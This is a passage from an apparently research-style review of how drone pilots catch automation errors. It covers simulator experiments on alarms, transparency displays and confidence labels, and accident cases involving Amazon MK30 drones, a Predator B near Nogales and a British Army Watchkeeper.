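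The changes of level may have helped simply by keeping people alert. In a test with 24 participants, the team compared changes based on performance with changes at set times and found no significant difference. If changes at set times work as well, a control station could use them without measuring the pilot's performance. But these experiments measured speed and accuracy on the task, so they do not show whether changing the level helps people catch automation errors.

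In another experiment, participants chose the level of autonomy themselves. Highly extraverted people tended to choose the highest level, where they only had to respond if they wanted to veto a recommendation, while less extraverted people preferred to give consent. If the level affects how many errors people catch, letting pilots choose it could make detection rates for the same drone vary from pilot to pilot.

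### An automated pilot that failed without warning

Most of these errors were planned, but *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, describes an experiment that included some unplanned ones. Twenty-eight people, none in a pilot's role, sat in a simulated aircraft cabin and identified ships while an automated pilot flew. Enemy ships could damage the aircraft if it entered their danger zones. The participants played onboard crew rather than remote pilots, but they too had to notice when the automation was going wrong and override it.

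The simpler version of the automated pilot followed a fixed search pattern, and the participant had to steer the aircraft around the danger zones. The other version avoided them by itself. At each moment, its software looked for the smallest change to the planned steering that would keep the aircraft out of every zone.

This protection greatly reduced damage when there were many fast ships. But sometimes the ships were so numerous that the software could not find a steering command that satisfied every constraint. It then failed silently, and the aircraft continued into a danger zone without any warning, though the participant could see it approaching the zone on the display. Participants who did not take over in time incurred damage, which the researchers interpret as over-reliance.

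This result is particularly relevant to run-time monitors because the part that failed was itself a safety mechanism, and it failed when the participant was busiest. If a pilot is supposed to catch whatever a monitor misses, the pilot's detection rate at that moment matters more than the average over the flight. Participants missed some silent failures, but Agbeyibor and colleagues do not report how many the participants caught in time, so the share missed is unknown.

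The researchers also tested situation awareness, meaning what participants knew about their surroundings. When there were many ships, 70.3% answered a question correctly after using the simpler automated pilot, compared with 44.4% after using the one that avoided danger zones. These percentages are consistent with 19 and 12 correct answers out of 27.

Participants answered different questions after using the two versions, which weakens the comparison. After the simpler version, they had to say how many red targets had appeared, and an answer that was off by one counted as correct. After the other version, they had to choose the least populated quarter of the search area, which may have been harder. Eye tracking found no significant difference in how much participants looked at the control station with the two versions, so there was no sign that they had stopped watching. But a pilot can look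 at the right screen without noticing that the aircraft is heading for a danger zone.

### Trust and fatigue among trained operators

Professional drone operators may monitor automation differently from students and volunteers. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested 22 qualified US Army drone operators in the Army's simulator. Each controlled the camera of one Gray Eagle drone for 60 minutes while an automatic aid reported possible armoured vehicles. For half of the operators, 90% of the aid's reports were correct; for the rest, 70% were. The operators had to check each report and confirm or deny it.

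This design could have shown how often operators caught false warnings, since they had to decide whether each reported vehicle was there. The researchers recorded how operators used the aid, but the published results are about trust. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the aid on two standard questionnaires. (For one questionnaire, the published t value of 3.0 is inconsistent with the p value of 0.77 and may be a misprint for 0.30.) The group with the more accurate aid did score higher on a single question about whether they would believe the system rather than themselves when uncertain.

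The aid's accuracy seemed to affect trust most among tired operators, who took part in the evening after working days of more than 12 hours. The most fatigued operators trusted the accurate aid much more than the inaccurate one, while the difference was small among the least fatigued. This result is tentative because the analysis divided 22 people by two levels of accuracy and three levels of fatigue, leaving fewer than four per combination on average. Wilson and colleagues had planned to recruit 34 people, but pandemic restrictions prevented it.

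*Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019), a larger experiment, found something similar. Its 131 participants carried out surveillance with several simulated drones. Those using less reliable automation depended on it less as the session went on and they grew tired. One explanation is that checking the automation is an extra job, so tired people save effort by making their own decisions.

Operators who depend less on automation do not necessarily detect its errors better. A tired operator who ignores the automation avoids its wrong advice but also loses its correct advice, so researchers need to count how often the operator rejects each. Cummings and Mitchell's test of increasing levels of decision support for one operator with several drones needs the same counts. They found that operators' strategies changed little between levels when workload was low, but operators can keep the same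 strategy and still miss errors.

### What each experiment measured

Only two of these sources compare how many errors or failures people caught under different conditions. The others give examples of missed errors or measure something that may influence detection.

| Source | People | Aircraft per person | What it shows about catching errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wickens and colleagues | 39 student pilots | 1 | Share of aircraft failures caught with different warning systems |
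| Rebensky and colleagues | 41 volunteers, mostly with little or no drone experience | 4 | Fewest wrong labels corrected and fewest missed targets found under veto |
| Ruff and Calhoun | Varied between experiments | 1 or 3 in the first experiment | Example of a routing error missed after a run of correct routes |
| Agbeyibor and colleagues | 28 volunteers | 1 | Damage after silent failures; answers about the situation |
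| Wilson and colleagues | 22 Army operators | 1 | Trust only |
| Wohleber | 131 participants | Several | Surveillance accuracy and dependence on the automation |

It is reasonable to expect detection to get worse as the pilot's attention is divided between more drones, but the experiments in the table do not show how quickly. Ruff and Calhoun's first experiment varied the number of vehicles, but its main published result is about the time taken to choose routes. Rebensky's team tested only one number of drones, four, which they chose because earlier studies had found that people struggle with three or more.

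The two sources that compare error detection also do not report false alarm rates, meaning how often people overruled automation that was right. Participants under consent might have corrected more labels because they were better at recognising wrong ones, or because they changed labels more readily, whether right or wrong. The accuracy scores suggest that they did not change many correct labels to wrong ones, but the scores are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

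### From the simulator to real flights

Errors are much more frequent in these experiments than in flight. Each of Rebensky's participants encountered 14 drone errors in 20 minutes, or 42 an hour. If an automated function on a real drone makes one error in 1,000 flight hours, a pilot who flies 500 hours a year will encounter one every two years on average.

This difference matters because people may respond differently to a first error than to later ones. Some of Agbeyibor's participants said they trusted the automated pilot less after it failed, which would make them more likely to watch for another failure. An average over many errors can therefore overstate how often people catch the first. For example, if participants caught 30% of first errors and 80% of later ones, their average detection rate over 14 errors would be (0.30 + 13 × 0.80) / 14 ≈ 76%. For a pilot who sees an error every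 two years, the relevant rate may be closer to 30%.

The researchers also told participants to expect errors. The student pilots knew whether their warning system was imperfect, and Rebensky's participants knew roughly how reliable their system was. This is fair to the participants and makes their behaviour easier to interpret, but it gives them a reason to check for errors, which a working pilot may not have. Five-minute missions are also too short to show the loss of attention that Bainbridge describes after about half an hour.

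Sibley, Coyne and Sherwood argue in *Research Considerations and Tools for Evaluating Human-Automation Interaction with Future Unmanned Systems* that most experiments on supervising automation require frequent interaction, even though automation is generally meant to reduce the need for human involvement. Frequent interaction gives researchers plenty of performance data, but the results apply only to a limited range of missions. For example, a delivery pilot who watches uneventful flights for hours has a different job from a participant who labels a target every few seconds.

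Other differences could make detection rates lower in simulators than in real operations. Professional pilots have more training than most volunteers and more to lose from a crash. They may also be less busy than the student pilots, whose detection rates dropped only when failures coincided with a demanding camera task. It is therefore hard to say whether a simulator's rate is too high or too low for a particular operation.

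Selecting participants can also create bias. Rebensky's team excluded six people as outliers because of their trust ratings or the number of photographs they took themselves. Removing outliers can make averages more stable, but people with unusually high or low trust may be the ones who miss the most errors or intervene most often. A regulator would want to know about them, because an operator cannot assume that every pilot is close to average.

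These weaknesses are common in the wider literature. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), a report by an FAA-funded research alliance, reviewed about 100 papers related to supervising several drones. Most tested people in simulations, and none was a field study of aircraft flying the kinds of missions operators plan. Participants generally had no drone pilot certificate or other flying experience, and most simulations did not model aircraft control realistically. Researchers relied heavily on questionnaires about workload, trust and awareness, and very few measured safety outcomes such as collisions or lost aircraft.

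The largest group in the reviewed studies had 20 vehicles, but ASSURE also considered deliveries in which one person supervises up to 100 drones. Extrapolating a detection rate from four drones to 100 would require new data, since even how the pilot monitors them would probably have to change.

Comparisons between conditions are more useful than the rates themselves. The student pilots' results are good reason to expect false alarms to slow responses when a pilot is busy, even if the true detection rate in service is not 42%. Rebensky's results are a weaker reason to prefer a design that asks for consent to one that acts first, especially if a wrong decision would be hard to reverse. Even these comparisons could change when errors are rare. A pilot who has confirmed 10,000 correct decisions may press the button without looking, and consent would then lose much of its advantage over veto.

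A more realistic experiment would use trained pilots, long sessions and one unexpected error per pilot. It would be expensive because each pilot would provide only one observation. If the true detection rate were 70%, researchers would need about 80 pilots to estimate it to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. With 11 operators, the size of each group in the Army study, the margin of error would be about 27 points.

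## Experiments on displays and cues that help operators catch errors

Operators may miss automation errors because people are poor at monitoring machines, or because the control station shows them too little. Engineers can do much more about the second cause, so several experiments have changed what operators see or hear and measured whether they perform better. The results suggest that error detection can be improved, but also that a display can make operators more accurate overall without helping them catch more errors.

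### Sound, automation and flying experience

In his 2012 experiment, Williams tested whether sound could replace some of the cues that remote pilots lose by staying on the ground. Each of 32 people supervised one simulated aircraft for about 40 minutes. Half were qualified pilots of manned aircraft, and half had never flown. Some steered by clicking buttons for heading and altitude, while others had automation that followed the route. Some heard the engine and a beeping alarm, while others had only the screen. These three differences gave eight combinations, with four people in each.

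Every flight had four failures, each in the engine or the heading control. When the engine failed, the engine speed figure turned red. When the heading control failed, the aircraft drifted, and the heading figure turned red once it was 10 degrees off. Participants who had sound also heard the alarm beep. The correct response was to press a recovery button.

| Response | With sound | Without sound |
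|---|---|---|
| Did not respond to an engine failure within 5 seconds | 0 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Pilots who responded to heading drift before the warning | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Non-pilots who responded to heading drift before the warning | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Sound seems to have helped with engine failures, but the evidence is weaker than reported. The published p value of 0.033 comes from a chi-squared test, which is unreliable for such small counts. Fisher's exact test, which suits them better, gives about 0.10. Participants heard both the alarm and the engine noise or neither, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two sounds.

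The alarm may have made pilots slower to act on heading failures. Three pilots without sound noticed the drift and pressed the button before the figure turned red, but no pilot with an alarm did. Some participants noticed the drift early, moved the cursor over the button and then waited for the warning, which the instructions had said would appear at 10 degrees. In a silent failure no warning comes, so a pilot who waits for one may use up the time budget.

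The level of automation did not significantly affect how people responded to failures. Williams had expected people with the automated route to become complacent, and he suggests the flight may have been too short or the task too simple for that to happen. With so few people in each combination, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

Flying experience affected how people used information on the screen. The aircraft started about 3 degrees off course, and the display showed its distance from the route. Every pilot who was steering corrected the heading, but several non-pilots did not. Williams finds it hard to believe that only the pilots noticed, so some non-pilots may have seen the deviation without thinking they should correct it. One experienced pilot zoomed the map in to follow the route more precisely and missed nearby traffic as a result.

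### Comparing the camera view with the map

A red figure or an alarm is useful only if the system can detect that something is wrong. If a drone receives a false satellite position, the map can show it exactly on its route while it is flying somewhere else, so nothing on the map looks unusual. The camera does not depend on the satellite signal, so an operator can check whether the roads and buildings on camera match the drone's position on the map.

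Researchers tested how well people make this comparison in RESCHU-SA, a simulator in which one person supervises several drones. The 36 participants each completed two 18-minute sessions, one with three drones and one with six. Their main task was to count road intersections in the camera pictures, and they also had to steer the drones around hazard areas. Over the two sessions, they received 15 messages warning that a particular drone's position might be false. Eight of the warnings were correct and seven were false alarms. After each message, the participant could look at the camera picture and the map, and either send the drone home or let it continue.

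Participants recognised 78% of the false positions and wrongly rejected 16% of the true ones. From these two rates:

d′ = z(0.78) − z(0.16) = 0.772 − (−0.994) ≈ 1.77

This is a fairly good result for people who had only a tutorial and a practice session. Although the drones suffered more than three times as much damage from hazard areas when participants supervised six instead of three, the participants' decisions about positions did not differ significantly. A likely reason is that the messages identified which drone to check, so participants didn't have to look at each one to find the error.

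Participants most often used unusual road patterns as landmarks, and 86% of the decisions based on them were correct. The figure was about 81% for distinctive buildings and 80% for places where land meets sea. Decisions were better among participants who played video games more often, and the two who played every day made no mistakes.

Successful participants also tended to decide faster, but difficult cases probably take longer and lead to more mistakes, so hurrying would not necessarily help. Time spent checking positions did not make the intersection counts less accurate. However, participants who spent longer counting made fewer correct decisions about positions, which suggests that the two tasks may compete for attention.

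The 78% measures how well people check a position after a warning. The researchers deliberately did not test how often people would notice a false position without a warning. The drones also turned at least 30 degrees off course, which is probably much easier to see than a slow drift.

About half of the warnings in the experiment were true. If only 1 in 100 were true in service, the same two rates would give about 20 needless returns for each false position caught (0.16 × 99 / 0.78 ≈ 20). Operators might then check less carefully, as the student pilots with frequent false alarms appeared to do.

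### Showing the reasons for advice

Another way to help operators is to show them why the automation recommends something, which human factors researchers call transparency. A common model has three levels: the automation's goal, the reasons for its advice, and the predicted result of following it.

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, compared three levels of transparency in software that helped participants direct several uncrewed vehicles by recommending a main plan and an alternative. The main plan was wrong on three of every eight missions. Performance and trust improved as transparency increased, while workload and response time did not rise.

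Performance can improve because people catch more errors or because they accept more of the correct advice. Researchers at the University of Western Australia have since measured the two effects separately.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose between two vehicles for each of 200 missions. They had to weigh travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery, and allow for conditions such as rain along the route. Software recommended one of the vehicles but was wrong on 25% of missions. The basic display showed how much weight the software gave each criterion. The more transparent display added charts of the software's calculations, with a symbol for each condition they included. If the software had left out the rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the chart, so a careful participant could find the mistake.

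With the more transparent display, students accepted more of the correct advice, made correct decisions faster and reported a lower workload. But they did not reject significantly more of the wrong advice. The display made them better at distinguishing right from wrong advice but also more willing to agree with the software, and for wrong advice these two effects roughly cancelled out.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose software gives 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong.

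| | Basic display | Transparent display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Correct advice rejected | 12 of 90 | 5 of 90 |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 90% |
| d′ | 1.11 | 1.59 |

The operator makes better decisions with the transparent display, and needless interventions fall by more than half. But the detection rate is 50% with both displays, so the operator misses the same five errors.

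Reliable automation may make this problem worse. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 193 people a similar task with software that was either 65% or 90% reliable. People succeeded if they accepted correct advice and also judged correctly whether the information behind it was accurate. They succeeded more often and decided faster with high transparency than with medium. With medium transparency, people rejected more correct advice when the software was less reliable, and high transparency prevented this increase. But even with high transparency, people accepted more wrong advice when the software was more reliable.

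Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people check advice less when it has usually been right. If so, a detailed display may help least with aircraft automation, which should be right far more than 90% of the time. A more transparent display can even reduce error detection. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and others in which people with such a display rejected wrong advice less often.

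To find out why people accept wrong advice, researchers need to know whether those people looked at the evidence. A clearer chart might help an operator who misunderstands the chart, but not one who never looks at it. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023) measured how often people verified the automation and how accurate their decisions were.

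### Confidence labels

Software can also show the operator how likely its advice is to be right. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, about half of the students saw a label with each recommendation. "Highly confident" meant a 90% chance of being right, and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. Overall, students with the labels did no better than those without them.

When the software's advice was labeled only somewhat confident, participants rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the correct advice, and they took longer to decide. The label made them more suspicious, but their ability to tell wrong advice from correct advice, measured by d′, did not change significantly.

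The problem may be that advice with a 60% chance of being right is still usually worth following. Someone who rejected 100 such recommendations would avoid 40 errors but lose 60 correct answers. An earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, on pilots' decisions about in-flight icing, had a better result. Pilots who saw the automation's current confidence were less likely to accept its wrong advice. Low-confidence advice in that experiment was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting all of it was a good rule.

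A confidence label is useful if low confidence reliably identifies bad advice, but it may not do so when a sensor fails. If an altimeter gives steady, plausible readings that are 150 feet too high, the software may not lower the confidence it reports.

### Explanations on request

Operators might read an explanation more carefully if they had asked for it. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in two experiments that let participants choose between the basic and detailed displays on each mission. In the first experiment, 73 students used software that was right 80% of the time.

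Across the two experiments, participants chose the detailed display on 41% of missions. They chose it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when a wrong decision would cost them more money. Decisions were no more accurate with a choice of display than with either fixed display.

In these experiments, even a fixed detailed display made decisions faster but not more accurate. But when Tatasciore and colleagues combined the results with those of their earlier studies, greater transparency improved accuracy and reduced workload. The benefit is therefore probably real, but too small or variable to appear in every experiment.

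Explanations given only on request are a poor defence against misleading output because people ask for them when they are in doubt. A pilot whose display shows a normal altitude has no reason to ask how the software calculated it. If a comparison is essential for safety, the display should probably show the evidence all the time, or software should make the comparison and alert the pilot to any disagreement.

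### The cost of explanations with four drones

In the Australian experiments, participants handled one mission at a time and had little else to do. A pilot supervising several drones may have to read an explanation from one while another needs attention. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) studied this problem with an interface for four search drones. When software on a drone detected mist or a person, for instance, the screen showed what it had detected and how the drone was responding.

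The researchers showed 78 crowd workers without drone experience one of five videos of simulated missions, each about 90 seconds long. Seven people with drone experience watched all five. Of the crowd workers who watched a video with brief explanations, 64% understood two simultaneous events and the drones' responses, compared with 48% for a similar video with detailed explanations. Only about 16 crowd workers watched each video, so the difference is two or three people, which is weak evidence that shorter explanations are better.

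People can know what a drone is doing without realizing that it has made a mistake. In one video, the software mistook an object on the ground for a person, and the drone started following it. Crowd workers answered 23% of the questions about the mission correctly, compared with 62.5% for a video in which the software correctly detected mist. Five of the seven experienced viewers also believed that the drone had found a person.

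Most of the crowd workers who watched the video of the mistaken detection said they had looked at the drone's camera picture or wanted to. Ten comments on that video mentioned difficulty recognising objects in the picture. Viewers could check the software's label against the picture, but the picture was apparently too unclear to show that the label was wrong.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations increased automation bias. Their experiment cannot show this, because every video included some explanation. It does show that a brief explanation and a camera picture are not enough to prevent people from accepting an error.

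Checking was also harder when two events happened at once. When viewers needed the camera pictures to verify them, only about 20% reported looking at both. The median workload score was about 85 in these videos, compared with 66 and 72.5 in the two videos with a single event.

To save attention, the interface showed detailed explanations only when the software's confidence was low. This rule is dangerous when the software is confident but wrong. In one video, the software reported an event incorrectly with high confidence, so viewers did not get the detailed explanation. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang also recommend prioritising explanations of behaviour that could endanger the mission. That rule is better for safety because it depends on how much harm an error could do rather than on whether the software detects the error.

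### When an independent view is out of date

An independent source of information can help people notice a problem without slowing them down much. Andersson and Othman (2026) tested this in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology. Their 33 participants watched simulations of a self-driving ground vehicle with a drone flying ahead of it. In half of the cases, the drone's view conflicted with the ground vehicle's sensor data. Participants were more likely to take manual control when the two conflicted, but they did not take significantly longer to decide.

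More interventions are not necessarily better, because the drone's view may be out of date. The drone passes each place before the ground vehicle arrives, so a truck that was blocking the road may have moved by then. Andersson and Othman warn that many small differences of this kind could act as false alarms. They propose replaying the drone's view when the vehicle reaches the same place and showing how much time has passed between the two views.

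Remote pilots could have a similar problem when they compare a camera picture with a map. If a drone flies at 20 metres per second and its picture arrives two seconds later than its position data, the picture shows a place 40 metres behind the drone's position on the map. A pilot who doesn't know about the delay could mistake this gap for a position error.

### Independent information and repeated data

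A cue can expose a bad sensor reading only if it doesn't depend on the same reading.

| Cue | Independent of the data that may be wrong? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm or red figure | No, if the faulty sensor also triggers it | A wrong reading that stays within normal limits |
| Engine sound | Yes, if it comes from a microphone on the aircraft | Failures that do not change the sound |
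| Camera view compared with the map | Yes, for satellite position | Position errors in cloud, in darkness or over open water |
| Chart of the software's reasoning | Only partly: it shows the calculation but repeats the data | Correct calculations from false data |
| Confidence label | No | Errors the software makes with high confidence |
| View from another vehicle | Yes, if it has its own sensors | Changes since it took the picture |

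The source of an engine sound affects which errors it can help a pilot catch. If the control station produces the sound from the engine speed reading, a faulty sensor will make a failed engine sound healthy. The sound cannot reveal that the reading is wrong, though it may still help a pilot notice a correct reading sooner.

The charts in the Australian experiments worked as a check because the map was always right. On a real drone, the map and the software's calculation could both use the same false position. The chart would then show sound reasoning from a false starting point, and might make the pilot more confident in the wrong result. In the earlier formula with shared causes, independent information can reduce b, the share of errors that also corrupt what the pilot sees, while showing the same data more clearly can only raise d, the detection rate for the other errors.

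The camera, like the second altimeter in the earlier example, helps only if somebody makes the comparison. Without the messages in the false-position experiment, a pilot would have to compare the camera image with the map throughout every flight, perhaps for years, to catch one false position.

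## Accidents in which the automation was wrong or was wrongly overruled

Researchers choose the errors in a simulator study in advance, but accident investigators have to reconstruct them from flight data, recordings and interviews, and work out what the crew could have known at the time. Four well-documented accidents show different ways supervision can fail. An Amazon delivery drone in Oregon shut down in the air and fell too fast for anyone to intervene. Another in Arizona hit a crane that went up after the morning safety check. The crew of a Predator B near Nogales, Arizona, discovered their mistake only after losing contact with the aircraft. The pilot of a British Army Watchkeeper cut the engine while the aircraft was climbing away safely.

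### Two delivery drones that shut down in the air

Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg account based partly on documents from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes two crashes on 16 December 2024. Amazon was testing its MK30 drone at a range in Pendleton, Oregon. The MK30 has six propellers, takes off vertically, cruises like a plane and lands by itself. The first drone dropped a package at a dummy house, flew back and started to land. At 217 feet, it cut the power to all its propellers and fell. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet.

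Faulty readings from the lidar, which measures height with laser pulses, had led the software to register a landing. Stopping the propellers is correct once a drone is on the ground, so the software's only error was registering the landing. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a database copy of the NTSB record, gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update".

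Ignoring air resistance, an object dropped from height h reaches the ground after √(2h/g) seconds. The first drone, at 66 metres, would have fallen for √(2 × 66 / 9.81) ≈ 3.7 seconds, and the second for about 3.4. A remote pilot with a one-second link delay would have had less than 3 seconds to see the problem and restart six motors, which would then have needed time to stop the fall. Even a pilot who noticed immediately could hardly have saved the aircraft, so this was a case in which no person was able to act.

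There was a slightly better chance to intervene with the second drone, because someone who saw the first one fall had four minutes to realise that the other might have the same fault and stop it from landing the same way. But a drone that depends on its own software to land must eventually use it, unless it has another safe way to come down.

A different kind of sensor might have prevented both crashes. The previous model, the MK27, also had two metal prongs underneath, called squat switches, which pushed in when the drone touched the ground. A person familiar with the design told Bloomberg that the MK27 confirmed a landing only if two of its three sensors agreed. Suppose each sensor has a chance p = 0.001 of falsely indicating a landing on a given flight. With the lidar alone, one flight in 1,000 has a false landing signal. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two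 are wrong is:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.000003

That is about three flights in a million. The two switches might not be fully independent of each other, because ice or mud could jam both. But they would be largely independent of the lidar, because a software update that corrupts the laser reading cannot physically press a switch.

Amazon called this interpretation misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented an accident. The company said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and now used several inputs, so that one wrong lidar reading could not cause a crash. The FAA approved changes to the altitude sensing in March 2025.

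Sources also disagree about the weather. Bloomberg reported that the drones were flying in light rain and that the update had made the lidar more prone to false readings in rain. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. If rain caused the false readings, Amazon could have reduced the risk by limiting the operational design domain to dry weather, but that restriction would not have helped if the air was already dry.

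The MK30's landing would probably be classified as JARUS level 4 or 5. At level 5, the pilot normally cannot intervene, which correctly implies that nobody would catch the error. But the MK27's automatic landing would probably have had the same level, even though it required confirmation from a second sensor and the MK30's apparently did not.

### A crane that went up after the morning check

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones on commercial flights hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. Most of this timeline comes from NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025), an independent site's copy of the factual report on the first drone. The last entry comes from NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025), the record for the other drone.

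| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a building site |
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scan the area and find no obstructions |
| 07:30 to 08:00 | Workers erect the crane |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone climbs and leaves the delivery centre |
| 09:49:03 | Its recorded data stop at a height of about 200 feet, some 150 feet from the crane |
| About 09:58 | A second drone hits the crane |

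The planned route was at about 200 feet. The crane operator estimated that the crane reached 197 feet and that the drones hit it between 150 and 165 feet.

The route was clear when the ground crew checked it but not when the drone flew it. Hobbs described a similar problem with an outdated lost link procedure, but in that case the next crew found the error in time. According to FLYING, the MK30 also has an onboard perception system and is designed to make a precautionary landing when it encounters an unexpected obstacle. The factual report doesn't explain why these safeguards didn't prevent the collision, and it doesn't mention any alert to a remote pilot.

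The time available to catch the error depends on who could have found it. At the MK30's usual speed of about 67 miles an hour, the drone would cover the last 150 feet in 1.5 seconds, which is too short for a remote pilot to react. Ground crews had longer, because the crane had been standing for at least 109 minutes by then. Amazon's crews normally scanned twice a day, and the next scan was due around midday. Had they scanned hourly, the 08:58 scan should have found the crane 51 minutes before the first collision.

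This was an undetected error when the first drone crashed. The crane operator felt the impact, stopped work and was looking into it when the second drone arrived about nine minutes later, but had no control over Amazon's drones. The second crash might not have happened if Amazon had had a rule that kept other drones off a route as soon as one unexpectedly lost contact there.

Obstacle avoidance on this flight would probably be classed as JARUS level 4, which assumes that the machine can detect a problem and alert the pilot. The level sets no limit on the age of the obstacle information, which was almost three hours old on this flight.

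### An engine shutdown near Nogales

The Predator B that crashed on 25 April 2006 was patrolling the border for US Customs and Border Protection. Its technician misread an alarm, which was one event in a longer sequence that the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) reconstructs to the second.

The control station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. Each had a lever whose function depended on what the console was controlling. The lever's middle position closed the engine's fuel valve on the console flying the aircraft and locked the lens aperture on the camera console.

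When the pilot's console froze, he decided to fly from the camera console. The checklist required him to match the two levers first and to have a pilot at each console, but he was in a hurry and did not use it. The lever on the camera console was in the middle position, so transferring control cut off the fuel.

| Time | Event in the log |
|---|---|
| 03:32:57 | Control passes to the camera console |
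| 03:32:58 | The lever is in the "stop" position |
| 03:33:01 | An engine-out warning appears on the display |
| 03:33:15 | The camera picture disappears |
| 03:33:48 | A speed warning appears; the nose pitches up, then down |
| 03:34:11 | The aircraft starts a left turn |
| 03:35:03 | All telemetry and video stop |
| About 03:50 | The aircraft hits the ground |

The pilot noticed the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why. According to the technician, the pilot said the second console had locked up too. They switched off the ground transmitter to start the lost link procedure, which they expected to make the aircraft climb to 15,000 feet and fly a stored route, but without an engine it could only descend. An instructor the pilot had phoned arrived shortly afterwards and saw that the levers were in the wrong positions, but by then the aircraft was too low for a direct radio link.

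The crew detected this error too late. They had 122 seconds between the engine-out warning and the end of telemetry. Moving one lever forward in that time would have reopened the fuel valve, and the engine normally restarts automatically with the lever in that position. The aircraft stayed in the air for about another 15 minutes, but the crew had probably lost their chance to correct the error by switching off the transmitter. They could not use the backup satellite link because the aircraft had shut it down to save battery power after the engine stopped.

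The pilot detected the frozen console immediately, but his attempt to recover from that fault created a worse one. The fuel valve worked correctly, closing in response to the lever's position.

A U.S. Air Force investigation of a more recent accident involving an MQ-9A, a military aircraft of the same family, shows that detecting a failure quickly may not save the aircraft. The engine lost torque at 17:00:18, and the throttle went to full power 28 seconds later. The crew worked through checklists for 16 minutes, but the engine had internal damage and they had to bring the aircraft down in the water. At Nogales the engine was undamaged, so recognising the shutdown could have saved the aircraft.

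The NTSB recommended changes to the alarms as well as to training. In the synopsis of its *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007), it called for visual and audible warnings of critical faults, such as a stopped engine or a frozen console, and for the warnings to be presented in order of urgency.

The Predator B's autopilot held the altitude, speed and heading that the pilot selected, which is roughly JARUS level 2. Control of the fuel valve was closer to level 1. These low levels correctly imply that the flight depended on the pilot, but they don't describe what happens when control moves from one console to another. When the crew switched off the transmitter, they also raised the whole flight to something like level 5, at a time when the aircraft could no longer climb.

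### Watchkeeper and the landing that looked wrong

Watchkeeper is a British Army surveillance drone with a wingspan of almost 11 metres. The Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK042) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019) explains that an onboard computer has full authority over the flying controls. The crew control the aircraft only by sending commands to the computer.

The Watchkeeper's landing software had been wrong before. In October 2014, it registered a landing while one aircraft was still on its final approach and pitched the aircraft into the ground, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors*. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) reports that the crew had engaged an override to make sure the aircraft landed before a storm arrived. Another Watchkeeper hit the runway in 2015 with its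 nose 35 degrees down, while its automatic landing aid was out of service.

On 13 June 2018, Watchkeeper WK050 had the opposite problem at West Wales Airport when its computer did not register that it had landed. *Report Reveals Watchkeeper Crashed into Tree near Aberporth*, a BBC story reposted by UAS Vision, quotes the military report on the accident. The aircraft touched down beyond its planned point and veered right. As it approached the end of the runway, the computer aborted the landing and increased engine power, and the aircraft climbed away. At about 12 metres, the pilot cut the engine. The aircraft glided over a road and hit a tree about 900 metres beyond the landing point.

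The investigators concluded that "the pressing of the engine cut was the cause of the accident". If the crew had done nothing, the aircraft would have finished its automatic go-around and could have made another approach. (Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* reverses this finding, apparently because a "no" went missing, and has the aircraft completing its go-around if the crew *had* taken control.)

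The automation failed to register the landing, but it was safe to climb away from the end of the runway, and the crew mistakenly overruled it. They had just seen the aircraft land late, veer off and then accelerate, which could easily look like a loss of control. Crew members who knew about the earlier Watchkeeper crashes also had good reason to distrust the aircraft's landing software.

The press accounts don't describe what was on the crew's screens or how long the climb lasted. At an assumed climb rate of 3 metres per second, the aircraft would have reached 12 metres in 4 seconds. The safest response was to wait, but to know that, the pilot had to recognise the climb as a go-around.

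In the earlier model, q is the chance that a needless intervention does as much harm as a missed error. For an engine cut at 12 metres, q is close to 1. If the pilot had commanded the aircraft to climb and circle instead, q would have been close to 0, because the aircraft was already climbing. Designers can therefore reduce this kind of accident by giving pilots a reversible option that is as quick to use as the engine cut, even if no one's judgement improves.

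Watchkeeper's automatic landing is roughly at JARUS level 3, where the pilot's ability to intervene is treated as a protection. In WK050's case, the intervention caused the crash. The aircraft would probably have survived at level 5, where the pilot could not have cut the engine. This doesn't justify removing the control, because another aircraft might really be heading for a building.

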